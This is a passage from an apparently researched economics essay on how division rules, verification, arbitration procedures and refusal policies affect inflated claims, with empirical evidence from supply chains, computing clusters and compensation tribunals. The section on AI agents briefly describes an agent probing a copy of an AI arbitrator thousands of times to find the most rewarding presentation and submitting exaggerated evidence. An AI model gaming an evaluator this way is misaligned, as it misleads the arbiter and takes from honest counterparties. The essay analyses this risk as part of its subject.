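Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that a shortlist of this type is best when there are many applicants. With few applicants, the principal should choose the applicant with the highest claim but allow only claims between a lower and an upper limit. Beyond a certain number, more applicants do not help the principal, because penalties are limited and weak applicants must therefore still be given some chance of being chosen.

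### When some lies are impossible

Evidence may also rule out some lies but not others. Ann might be able to use an ambiguous invoice to claim 60 instead of 40, but have nothing that could support a claim of 80. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied this kind of partial verification in 1986 and found that asking for the truth is not always the best way to use partial verification.

Suppose a creditor may be owed 40, 60 or 80, and can exaggerate by one step at most. The court wants to pay 30 to a creditor who is owed 40, and 60 to one who is owed 60 or 80. If it takes claims at face value, a creditor who is owed 40 will claim 60 and receive 60. The court can instead pay 60 only to creditors who claim 80, and 30 to everyone else. A creditor who is owed 60 or 80 can then claim 80 and receive 60, while one who is owed 40 can claim at most 60 and receives 30. Everyone receives the intended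 amount because the court expects a creditor who is owed 60 to exaggerate.

This trick is possible because the smallest creditor can imitate the middle one, and the middle one can imitate the largest, but the smallest cannot imitate the largest. Green and Laffont showed that the court loses nothing by asking for the truth if any creditor who can imitate a second can also imitate everyone the second can.

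Nir Dagan, Roberto Serrano and Oscar Volij applied partial verification to taxes in 1999. In their model, taxpayers can hide income but cannot overstate it, perhaps because the authority asks to see the money. As Zumer and colleagues summarise the result, the authority can achieve the outcome of any tax method in equilibrium by having the taxpayers report everybody's income. The authority doesn't need to know any of the incomes, but the taxpayers must know one another's.

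Creditors are easier to deal with because they want to overstate their claims. If documents made overstatement impossible and cost nothing to provide, no creditor could gain by lying under any rule that satisfies claims monotonicity. Creditors would not need to know anything about what the others were owed.

### Tolerating some exaggeration

Falsifying a claim can take effort or money even if nobody checks it. A policyholder who exaggerates a loss may have to find old receipts or persuade a repairer to lie. Suppose exaggerating by $d$ costs the policyholder $d^2/40$, so the first false unit costs almost nothing and each further unit costs more. The insurer pays a fixed amount plus $s$ for each unit claimed. The policyholder exaggerates until the next unit costs as much as the insurer pays for it, at $d = 20s$.

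Losses of 40 and 80 are equally likely, and the insurer wants to pay 60 on average. The table compares three contracts, counting a payment error of $e$ as equivalent to a loss of $e^2/40$.

| Paid per unit claimed | Claims | Payments | Spent on exaggeration | Loss from wrong payments | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 100 | 40 / 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 50 / 90 | 50 / 70 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
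| 0 | 40 / 80 | 60 / 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The middle contract is the best, even though everyone exaggerates and nobody receives the right amount. Cutting $s$ slightly from full payment per unit noticeably reduces exaggeration and makes the payments only slightly wrong. If the insurer starts from a flat payment instead, raising $s$ slightly makes the payments noticeably more accurate and causes little exaggeration. If even the first false unit had a substantial cost, as in Zumer and colleagues' model, the insurer could stop all exaggeration by keeping $s$ below that cost.

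Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg studied contracts of this type in 1989 and found that the best contract sometimes gives nobody a reason to falsify and sometimes tolerates falsification. Keith Crocker and John Morgan applied the idea to insurance in 1998. The best contract in their model resembles the middle one in the table: it pays too much for small losses and too little for large ones, and policyholders exaggerate their losses.

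In these contracts, the insurer commits to a payment formula in advance. Navin Kartik's 2009 model has a listener who makes no such commitment and acts on what it believes. If larger lies cost more, almost everyone exaggerates and the listener discounts what it hears. Suppose the listener expects people to add 20, so it subtracts 20. If Ann is owed 40, she has to claim 60 for the listener to believe 40. If she told the truth, the listener would believe 20, so she has to spend money on exaggerating just to avoid losing out. Where claims have an upper limit, the parties with the largest entitlements run out of room to exaggerate and all make the same claim, so the listener can't tell them apart.

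The discount is accurate only if the listener knows how much the party making the claim exaggerates. Suppose half the parties never lie and the other half add 20. A claim of 60 could come from someone owed 60 or someone owed 40. If the two are equally likely, the listener's best estimate is 50, so an honest party loses 10 and a liar gains 10.

### What changes when the claimants are AI agents

Software agents can cryptographically sign a record of every order, delivery and payment. The signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. Ann's agent might present a trader's signed receipt for goods worth 40. A solvent trader would not sign for goods that never arrived, because he would have to pay for them, but a trader who is already bankrupt loses nothing by signing, since the money comes out of the other creditors' awards. The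 receipt is therefore better evidence if a trusted timestamp shows that the trader signed it while he still expected to pay his debts.

Signed records can also make true claims easier to prove, with less intrusion. Ann's agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that a bank-signed ledger records a debt of at least 40. This does not make false claims easier to prove, provided that the bank's entries are accurate.

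Where a court still relies on invoices, photographs or written statements, generative models make exaggeration cheaper because they can produce convincing forgeries at little cost. In the insurance example, suppose the cost of exaggeration falls to a fifth of what it was. Under the contract that pays one half per unit, policyholders now exaggerate by 50 instead of 10, and spend 12.5 on it instead of 2.5. The insurer's best response is to cut the payment per unit to one sixth. Someone who really lost 80 then receives 63.3 instead of 70, so cheap forgery hurts honest people with large losses.

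Agents may also be able to read each other's code before they negotiate. This would help make the auditor credible, because creditors could see that an auditing program will keep checking claims at the promised rate even if it never finds a lie. They would also need assurance that the program they read is the one that runs. Ann's agent's code would reveal little about her entitlement, since an honest program can pass on a false invoice she supplied. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical. If an agent is built on a language model, most of its behaviour also depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably.

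Inspectable code can make bargaining harder as well as easier. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. For example, Ann may be able to use the technology that proves her debt to prove that she will refuse any settlement below 60.

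A party with good evidence may still hesitate to show it. Suppose the papers that prove Ann's loan also reveal that she needs money by Friday. If she shows them, Ben can delay to put pressure on her. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agents that can disclose private information conditionally. Ann's agent could commit to release the papers only if Ben's agent has committed to divide the estate by an agreed rule and to ignore the deadline. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that such commitments can support efficient agreements that private information would otherwise prevent. Their model assumes that agents can verify whatever others disclose, so the method gives people a reason to show true evidence but does not detect false evidence.

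When disclosure is free and verifiable, silence is informative too. If Ben knows that Ann could prove a debt of 80 if he owed her that much, and she doesn't, he will conclude that he owes less. A creditor who is owed 60 then has a reason to prove it, so that she isn't suspected of being owed only 40, and so on down the scale. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each made this argument in 1981. It fails if honest creditors may have lost their papers, because a creditor who is owed 80 might then stay silent for lack of proof.

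Some claims have no record to check them against. Two agents that worked on a joint project may disagree about whose contribution mattered more, and nobody could tell from a complete log of their work what would have happened had either been absent. They may also appeal to need or moral desert, where people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what follows. An audit cannot expose a lie if nobody can say what the truth would be, so arguing for an excessive claim costs no more than arguing for a reasonable one. Zumer and colleagues' bounds then imply that no division rule can guarantee honesty among three or more parties. With two parties, a rule can do so only if the cost is exactly one half per unit, and even then, under the contested garment rule, Ann would do equally well with any claim from 20 to 100.

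The parties could replace contribution with something measurable, such as hours of computing time or lines of accepted code. An auditor could check those numbers, but the agents could pad them with real but useless work, as Ann did under her old contract. Alternatively, the parties could use a procedure that makes excessive demands risky without requiring proof of what anyone contributed, as final-offer arbitration tries to do.

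## Can the bargaining procedure discourage inflated claims without proof?

When nobody can prove who deserves what, Ann and Ben can let an arbitrator decide. Whether an excessive demand benefits the person who makes it then depends on how the arbitrator uses their demands.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose Ann demands $a$ of the 100 for herself and Ben offers her $b$. An arbitrator who splits the difference awards her

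$$\frac{a + b}{2}$$

Each unit Ann adds to her demand brings her half a unit, however high the demand is, and each unit Ben takes off his offer saves him half a unit. Ann therefore demands 100, Ben offers nothing, and they get 50 each, as they did when both could claim freely up to the same cap. If only one of them is moderate, that person gets less. For example, if Ann asks for the 40 she lent and Ben still offers nothing, she gets 20.

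The same arithmetic discourages compromise before arbitration. If Ann lowers her demand by 10 and the talks fail anyway, the arbitrator awards her 5 less. Economists call this the chilling effect of arbitration on bargaining.

Studies disagree on whether arbitrators split the difference. Bloom, in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that arbitrators who were free to choose any award tended to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they referred systematically to the facts, though much of the variation in their awards remained unexplained. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, studied practising arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical cases and found that awards depended both on the offers and on what the arbitrator thought appropriate. These arbitrators gave the offers less weight the further apart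 the offers were, so an absurd demand would gain little.

Awards can also fall in the middle even when the arbitrator ignores the offers, because parties who can roughly predict the award place their offers on either side of it. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, notes that Henry Farber gave this explanation in 1981.

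### Choosing one offer or the other

In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise* (Dworkin, 1977) credits the idea to Carl Stevens, who published it in 1966, although Alan Geare mentions a rival claim for a Toronto engineer in 1964. According to IZA World of Labor, a research review series, the method has been used in the Canadian transport and fishing industries and in Major League Baseball salary disputes.

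An arbitrator who thinks that Ann should get $s$ picks whichever offer is closer to $s$. Ann wins if $s$ is above the midpoint $m = (a + b)/2$. She and Ben don't know $s$, but they agree on how likely each value is. Let $F(m)$ be the probability that $s$ is below $m$, and $f(m)$ the probability density there. Ann's average award is

$$b + (a - b)\,(1 - F(m))$$

If she raises her demand by one unit, she gains a unit whenever she wins, which happens with probability $1 - F(m)$. But the midpoint also rises by half a unit, so with an additional probability of $f(m)/2$ she loses, and losing costs her $a - b$. Her best demand balances the two effects, and Ben's best offer does the same from his side:

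$$1 - F(m) = \frac{(a - b)\,f(m)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad F(m) = \frac{(a - b)\,f(m)}{2}$$

Together these give $F(m) = 1/2$ and $a - b = 1/f(m)$. The offers therefore lie equally far on either side of the arbitrator's median view.

Suppose the arbitrator's view of Ann's share follows a normal distribution centered on 30, with a standard deviation of 8. The gap between the offers is then about 2.5 standard deviations, or 20, so Ann demands 40 and Ben offers 20. The table shows what Ann would get from other demands if Ben still offers 20.

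| Ann's demand | Chance of winning | Average award, final-offer | Award if the arbitrator splits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 27.3 | 25 |
| 40 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 27% | 28.0 | 35 |
| 60 | 11% | 24.2 | 40 |
| 100 | almost 0% | 20 | 60 |

Final-offer arbitration punishes extreme demands, but Ann still asks for 10 more than the arbitrator is likely to think fair. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that such demands are typical. When there is an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, the offers are symmetric about the median of what the arbitrator might think fair and, for most common distributions, at least two standard deviations apart. To see why the offers don't meet, suppose both are 30. If Ann asks for slightly more and loses, she gets Ben's 30, which she would have had anyway. She therefore risks nothing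 by asking for more, and Ben likewise risks nothing by offering slightly less.

The result depends on how the arbitrator behaves. Rabow (1985) responded to Brams and Merrill with a different model of the arbitrator and found final-offer arbitration very effective.

Both sides make more extreme offers when the arbitrator is harder to predict. With a standard deviation of 16, Ann would demand 50 and Ben would offer 10. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, pointed out that this uncertainty also gives cautious parties more room to settle, because both want to avoid the gamble. The party that fears risk more makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often, but Farber also found that negotiated settlements go against that party. Suppose Ann would accept as little as a certain 29 instead of an even chance of 40 or 20, while Ben cares only about his average. They can then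 settle anywhere between 29 and 30. Any settlement below 30 gives Ann less than she would average in arbitration, and that loss is unrelated to what the trader owed her.

Final-offer arbitration doesn't stop false evidence either. If a forged invoice moves the arbitrator's likely view from 30 to 40, both offers move up by 10, and so does Ann's average award. The procedure restrains demands that go beyond what the arbitrator is likely to believe, so it works best when the arbitrator has independent information. When only the parties know the facts, the arbitrator also treats their offers as evidence. Gibbons (1988) analysed this kind of learning in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*.

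### Disputes in the laboratory

A procedure might still be useful if it frightened people into settling. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested this with a simulated arbitrator in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; final version 1992). They drew the "fair" awards from the same distribution under each procedure, so differences between real arbitrators could not affect the comparison. Bargainers failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. They failed much less often when there was no arbitration and failure to agree meant losing everything.

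Dickinson found a flaw in this design. Under conventional arbitration, participants had seen a list of 100 past awards, while under final-offer arbitration they had seen past pairs of offers and the arbitrator's choices. They may therefore have thought the final-offer arbitrator was more predictable, which would have made settling less attractive.

In Dickinson's own experiment, everyone saw 100 past draws of the arbitrator's view. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over two dollars in each of 20 rounds. Disputes were again more common under final-offer than conventional arbitration, but the evidence was weak. The difference was statistically significant in a basic regression ($p = 0.04$) but not after controlling for the pairs' characteristics and history ($p = 0.24$).

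Dickinson also tested combined arbitration, which Brams and Merrill proposed in 1986 to bring the offers together. If the arbitrator's view lies between the offers, the closer offer wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes that view. A bold demand no longer helps Ann when the arbitrator favours giving her more than she asks for, because she would get the higher amount anyway. In theory both offers should converge on the median, but in the experiment they stayed about as far apart as under final-offer arbitration, and disputes were at least as common.

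Dickinson's explanation is optimism. A party that expects to win sees little risk in a bold demand. In related experiments where the true average was 500, participants who wanted a low number expected 466 on average, and those who wanted a high one expected 524. Bazerman and Farber (1987) similarly report that negotiators, on average, saw a 68 percent chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer. The two sides' chances must add up to 100 percent, so many negotiators were too confident.

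Bazerman and Farber also report that in the field, parties settle much more often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration, the opposite of the laboratory result. The field comparison is hard to interpret because real procedures with the same name can follow different rules. In the laboratory, the simulated conventional arbitrator drew an award without looking at the offers, so exaggerating couldn't influence the award. The experiments therefore can't show whether final-offer arbitration does better than an arbitrator who splits the difference.

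### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Without an arbitrator, the parties can discourage exaggeration by refusing some unfair offers. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a party accept a bargain that is worse for it than a fair one only if the bargain is also worse for the other side. In a later version, the recipient refuses an unfair offer at random, just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

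Suppose Ann and Ben get nothing if they disagree, and Ben thinks an equal split is fair. Ann demands 60. If Ben accepts with probability $p$, she expects $60p$, and a fair offer would have brought her 50. Asking for more leaves her worse off if

$$60p < 50, \quad \text{so } p < \frac{5}{6}$$

If Ben accepts 80 percent of the time, Ann expects 48 and Ben expects 32, less than the 40 he would get by always accepting. But if he is sure to accept, Ann has no reason to offer him even 40.

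Ben also has to make larger demands less attractive than smaller ones. If Ann's expected payoff were 48 whatever she demanded, she would lose nothing by asking for 80 instead of 60. Ben could instead set her expected payoff at 50 minus a fifth of the amount by which her demand exceeds 50. He would then accept a demand of 60 with probability 0.8, for an expected payoff of 48, and a demand of 80 with probability 0.55, for an expected payoff of 44. Yudkowsky describes a similar sequence, in which each step further from fairness gives the other side less.

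The refusal must cost the proposer something. If a failed deal leaves Ann with $d$, a fair deal gives her $v$ and she demands $x$, Ben must accept with a probability below

$$\frac{v - d}{x - d}$$

If Ann would have 30 without a deal, the limit on Ben's probability of accepting her demand of 60 falls from 5/6 to 2/3. Yudkowsky adds that Ben must account for her other opportunities. If she can make the same demand of someone else, his refusal may hardly hurt her.

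Under this policy, Ann can't profit by pretending to believe that 60 is fair. But Ben sees only the demand, so he can't tell whether she is pretending. If she sincerely thinks she deserves 60 and won't offer him more than 40, he still has to refuse more than one time in six, and on average they lose at least 16.7 of the 100. A calculating liar would offer the equal split, which Ben never refuses, so these losses fall mainly on people who sincerely believe their claims.

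Yudkowsky's original example avoids this all-or-nothing gamble. Two agents can earn 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each by not cooperating. One thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11. They can settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second by cooperating less than fully. Each gets less than either idea of fairness would give it, so neither has an incentive to exaggerate, but both do better than with no deal.

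In the discussion under the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. If Ann thinks 60/40 is fair and Ben thinks 50/50 is, Ann gets 50 and Ben gets 40, so only 10 is wasted. Neither party's stated standard affects its own payoff. This is also true of equal division, but Armstrong's method takes account of what the parties say, although it wastes some of the money. However, Ann loses nothing by naming a harsher standard out of spite, or by promising a kinder one in return for a favour. Other commenters therefore preferred Yudkowsky's penalties, even very small ones.

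*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Players could still lie about the facts that determine what is fair, however they define these sets. Tom Shlomi warns in a comment on the method that parties can misreport how much they value an outcome. Suppose Ann says that carrying out the deal will cost her 20. If Ben believes her, he will think that 80 remains to share and that she should get 60, so that each ends up with 40. He will therefore accept her demand for 60 every time. If she made up the cost, refusing unfair offers has only led her to lie about her expenses instead of about what she considers fair, though an audit might detect a lie about expenses.

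The policy protects Ben from Ann's exaggeration, but it also lets him exaggerate. If Ann simply makes whatever offer serves her best, Ben can announce that anything less than 70 for him is unfair and refuse accordingly, and she will offer him 70. Ann can defend herself by having her own standard of fairness and refusing his excessive demands in the same way, which is why Yudkowsky assumes that both sides follow such a policy. Otherwise, one side can commit to an excessive demand, which works as a threat, and call it a principle of fairness.

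### When either side might be bluffing

People who believe they are in the right can sometimes go to court when talks fail. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, model how this affects people who know they are in the wrong. Each party is either justified or unjustified. A justified party insists on a fixed share and never gives in, while an unjustified party may imitate a justified one and give in later. Both parties lose by waiting. Holding out tends to raise a party's reputation, which is the probability the other party assigns to its being justified.

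Suppose Ann and Ben each demand 60 of the 100, so 20 is in dispute. At any moment either can give in and take 40. Ann can also issue an ultimatum that Ben must give in or go to court. If she is justified, she does so as soon as she gets the chance, for example when she finds a lawyer or a missing document. If she is unjustified, she can bluff by issuing an ultimatum at any time. The ultimatum costs Ann 8 and fighting it costs Ben 6. The court recognises a justified party, and if neither is justified it rules for Ben.

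An unjustified Ben receives 40 if he yields. If he fights, he keeps 54 after costs when Ann is bluffing and 34 when she is justified. He is indifferent between yielding and fighting when 30 percent of her ultimatums are bluffs, which is the equilibrium share. Ben would always yield if the share were lower, so Ann would want to bluff more, and he would always fight if it were higher, so bluffing would not pay. If fighting cost Ben only 2, the equilibrium share would be 10 percent.

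Ann can gain at most 20 by bluffing, and only if Ben is unjustified. Bluffing costs her 8, so she stops once Ben's reputation exceeds 60 percent. After that, only a justified Ann issues an ultimatum, and an unjustified Ben yields to it.

The option of going to court can hurt an unjustified Ann even if she never uses it. A justified Ann would probably have sued by now, so Ben becomes suspicious if Ann stays silent. Silence helps her reputation only when Ben expects an unjustified Ann to issue ultimatums more often than a justified one. Ekmekci and Zhang therefore find that court access can help an unjustified party only if its initial reputation is neither too low nor too high. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally patient, and justified parties get frequent chances to sue. With the costs above, court access never helps an unjustified Ann. If an ultimatum cost her only 4, it could help her when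 her initial reputation was between 70 and 80 percent.

When justified claims are very rare on both sides and the parties can choose among many possible demands, the outcome depends on very little. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rates at which waiting reduces the value of a deal to Ann and Ben, and let $\gamma$ be the rate at which a justified Ann would get chances to sue. Ann's share approaches

$$\frac{r_2}{\max(r_1, \gamma) + r_2}$$

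If waiting costs each of them 10 percent a year and chances to sue come less than once a decade on average, they split the estate equally. If Ann would get a chance to sue once a year when her claim is justified, her share falls to about 9 percent. The costs of the ultimatum and of fighting it don't affect this result.

This does not eliminate inflated claims, because Ben is almost certainly unjustified as well, and he gets the other 91 percent. When chances to sue are frequent, his best strategy is to make the greediest demand available. The court therefore discourages inflated claims only by the party that could have used it. If both parties can issue ultimatums often, the outcome can be inefficient even when justified claims are rare.

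In Ekmekci and Zhang's model, the ability to make a legal threat may help or harm the party that has it. Some places restrict such threats on the assumption that they help whoever makes them. California, Illinois and Texas, for example, bar lawyers from threatening criminal or disciplinary action to gain an advantage in settlement talks.

### What AI agents could supply

Ben's policy of refusing unfair offers requires commitment, because once Ann has demanded 60, he would rather take 40 than nothing. Yudkowsky assumes that the agents know each other's source code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use such knowledge to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they can prove that the other will cooperate too. A language model is far too complicated for such a proof, but Ben could leave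 the final decision to a program that applies the refusal probability and is short enough for Ann's agent to verify.

The random draw must be trustworthy too, since Ben would like to report every draw as an acceptance. The two agents can each choose a number, exchange cryptographic commitments so that neither can change its choice, and then combine the numbers. They must also make a refusal final. If Ann can return under a new name and try again, an acceptance probability of 0.8 becomes 0.96 over two attempts, and her expected payoff from demanding 60 rises from 48 to 57.6. Making a refusal final therefore requires the same persistent identities that protect a division rule from false claimants.

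Repeated dealings can partly replace commitment. Ben loses 40 today by refusing, but if his refusal convinces Ann to offer him 50 instead of 40 from then on, he recovers the loss after four more deals. A company whose agents negotiate thousands of deals under one policy has a strong reason to protect its reputation, and it can spread the loss from an occasional refusal across them. The company benefits only if the other side can tell that all its agents follow the same policy.

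An AI arbitrator could help if it had access to reliable records and the parties agreed in advance to accept its decision. The parties might be able to run a copy of it before making their offers. If this cut the standard deviation of their estimates of its view from 8 to 1, the gap between Ann's and Ben's final offers would shrink from 20 to 2.5. But Ann's agent could use the same copy to test thousands of ways to present her case, and submit the one that produced the highest award. Her final offer would then be close to the arbitrator's view, but her evidence would be exaggerated.

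## How much are claims inflated in practice, by people and by AI agents?

Outsiders usually see a party's claim but not its entitlement. In a laboratory, researchers can measure the exact gap between the two because they set the entitlements themselves. Elsewhere they have to rely on clues, such as an order that the buyer cancels once a shortage ends, or a court award far below the amount claimed.

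### Orders for scarce goods

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) call the padding of orders under proportional rationing the "rationing game". They count it among four causes of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely than the sales behind them and the swings grow as orders pass up the supply chain. For example, if shops add 30 percent to what they need and wholesalers add another 30 percent to the shops' orders, the manufacturer sees demand 69 percent above the true level. Lee and colleagues cite trade estimates that put the excess costs at 12.5 to 25 percent, but these figures cover all four causes, and nobody has separated out rationing's share of them.

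Their evidence that the problem is real comes mostly from what companies do about it. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard all rationed scarce products by past sales instead of current orders. A dealer can't inflate last year's sales, although one who expects a shortage could build up a record by selling at a discount beforehand. Other firms limit how much buyers can change their forecasts. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later, and may change it again by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, when the forecast becomes a binding order. This limits exaggeration without ending it, since a buyer that needs 100 units can forecast 168 and still use the two changes to cut it to 100.

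*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* lists past cases. Orders for memory chips soared after shortages in the 1980s. Apple regularly received inflated orders that customers cancelled as soon as the scarce products became available. Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on unneeded capacity and stock after a surge in orders for its LaserJet printers. A cancelled order is better evidence of inflated demand than a large order, but buyers also cancel when their own sales fall.

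In the laboratory, people inflate their orders substantially less than the Nash equilibrium predicts. Chen, Su and Zhao (2012) found this in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, where they paid participants to act as two retailers ordering from one supplier, which rationed its goods in proportion to orders. Participants came closer to the equilibrium with practice, but might never have reached it.

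This apparent restraint may be mostly error. Chen and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which people choose imperfectly and are unsure what the other retailer will do. If the best strategy is to order far more than one needs, most mistakes will be orders that are too small, so careless players will look honest. A later experiment supports this reading. In *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, Chen and Zhao (2015) made the retailers' own demand uncertain and found that theory also overstated how often people would order truthfully, since participants padded some orders when theory gave them no reason to.

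Suspicions of padded orders returned during the memory-chip shortage of 2026. In January, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the three big memory makers were asking customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, to check that demand was genuine. According to La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), which drew on the same report, an executive in the graphics-chip and server business said that some buyers order more than they need during shortages. The manufacturers' checks show that they feared padding, but not how much of it they found.

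The total of the orders doesn't show this either. In October, SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That could mean that buyers need everything they order, or that they need 1.2 times the supply and add two thirds to their orders. The company says the volumes under negotiation reflect actual purchasing plans, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports. It has good reason to reassure investors, but it also takes deposits under its long-term contracts, and these make it expensive for buyers to order chips they don't need.

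How expensive it is to ask for too much depends on the contract terms, which neither SK hynix nor Samsung discloses. A buyer that can cancel for free risks little. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* notes that both companies say contract volumes can still change with demand. Nvidia, a major buyer, has told the American securities regulator that it can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders.

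Developers who need electricity face the same choice. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* reports that applications for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, with data centres accounting for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has proposed charging commitment fees and requiring proof that a project is financially ready. The technology executive who wrote the article warns against assuming deception, because a developer who waits may lose access altogether. Some developers may not yet know how much power they will need, and applying is a small burden compared with being left without a connection.

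### Padded computing jobs

Companies that share a computing cluster among many users have caught people manipulating the rules. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues (2011) describe two cases, one of them at Yahoo, in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, a paper on dividing several resources, such as memory and processors, at once. Yahoo's cluster had separate slots for map and reduce, the two stages of a standard data-processing job. One user noticed that map slots were scarce, so he wrote his jobs as long reduce stages that also did the map work, to avoid waiting for map slots.

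In the other example, a large search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users put infinite loops into their programs to raise the measured use. As with Ann's useless work under her old contract, an audit of the load would find nothing wrong, because the machines really were running at full load.

Ghodsi and colleagues heard such stories from the people who run the clusters, so the stories are evidence that users do this but don't tell us how many do. Their remedy identifies the resource each user needs most, as a fraction of its total supply, and gives every user an equal fraction of that resource. If users need their resources in fixed proportions, they can't get more useful capacity by misstating those proportions. The method still has to count users, so somebody with two accounts could collect two shares.

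### What claimants ask for and what they get

Compensation cases have the best records of both claims and awards. The UN Security Council set up the UN Compensation Commission in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent. For environmental damage, governments claimed about $85 billion and received $5.3 billion, or 6 percent. Iraq eventually paid every award in full from its oil revenue, so the gap comes from how the Commission judged the claims, not from a shortage of money.

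Some of the gap surely reflects exaggeration. But the Commission paid only for direct losses that claimants could document, and a family that fled the war may have lost its receipts. It also refused to pay for losses caused only by the trade embargo against Iraq, however real they were. People who had left Iraq or Kuwait could claim a fixed sum of a few thousand dollars without proving what they had lost. Because the sum was fixed, they had no reason to exaggerate the size of their losses, but they did have a reason to file twice, and the Commission used computers to search for duplicate claims.

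Foreign investors who sue governments under investment treaties also receive much less than they ask for. Susan Franck found in 2007 that investors in early cases claimed about 343 million dollars on average, while tribunals awarded about 10 million. That comparison includes cases investors lost. Among investors who won, the average award was about 40 percent of the claim, according to a 2017 review by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

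Such ratios are a poor measure of exaggeration, as the largest award shows. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos 50 billion dollars of the 114 billion they had claimed. The tribunal put their losses at 66.7 billion, then deducted a quarter because they were partly to blame. About 17 billion of the 64 billion gap therefore came from their share of the blame rather than the size of their losses. The rest came from disagreements about how to value the company, and a claimant can choose a generous valuation method without stating anything false.

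A claimant who asks for 100 and receives 40 may have been honest and received too little, having lost 100 but been able to prove only 40. Another who asks for 100 and receives 40 may have lost 20 and persuaded the court to pay double. The records look the same in both cases.

Experiments can avoid this problem by holding the facts constant. In *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) had mock jurors read about a woman suing her health plan, claiming that its birth control pills had given her ovarian cancer. Only the amount she asked for varied between jurors.

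| Amount requested | Average award |
|---|---|
| $100 | about $990 |
| $20,000 | about $36,000 |
| $5 million | about $440,000 |
| $1 billion | about $490,000 |

The jurors used no formula, but they still awarded more when the woman asked for more. Between requests of 20,000 dollars and 5 million, each additional dollar requested raised the award by about 8 cents. Above 5 million, asking for more added almost nothing, although even a demand for a billion dollars did not lower the award. Jurors also thought it more likely that the pills had caused the cancer when she asked for more. In a real trial, the defence can argue for a low figure, which may weaken the effect.

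### When people hold back

The prediction that everyone claims the maximum assumes that nobody minds lying. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) tested that assumption in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* by combining data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In the typical experiment, participants roll a die in private, report the result, and receive more money for a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenters know how often each number should come up. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

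Die-roll experiments could overstate or understate how much people would inflate a debt. The experimenter provides the money, so a lie takes nothing from other participants, whereas Ann's false claim would reduce Ben's award. But someone who reports a six after rolling a two knows that it is a lie, while Ann can tell herself that the trader also promised her something for her trouble. People also vary widely around the average, and under most division rules a few determined liars can take a good deal from everybody else.

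States hold back too, at least when they claim territory. In *Aims, Claims, and the Bargaining Model of War*, Kenneth Schultz and Hein Goemans (2019) use maps of disputed land to argue that territorial claims are bounded, meaning that a government usually demands a particular area and does not simply enlarge the demand when it becomes more powerful. Models of war often assume instead that each country wants everything and would take as much as its strength allowed.

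This is evidence against the idea that claims always escalate when nobody can enforce a limit, but it does not show that the claims are honest. A government may pick an old frontier because it sincerely believes in it, or because other countries would not take a larger claim seriously. It may also avoid inventing claims because its citizens would later expect it to pursue them. Two software agents dividing a budget have no old frontiers to appeal to and no citizens watching, so they may not show the same restraint.

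### Exaggeration that people believe

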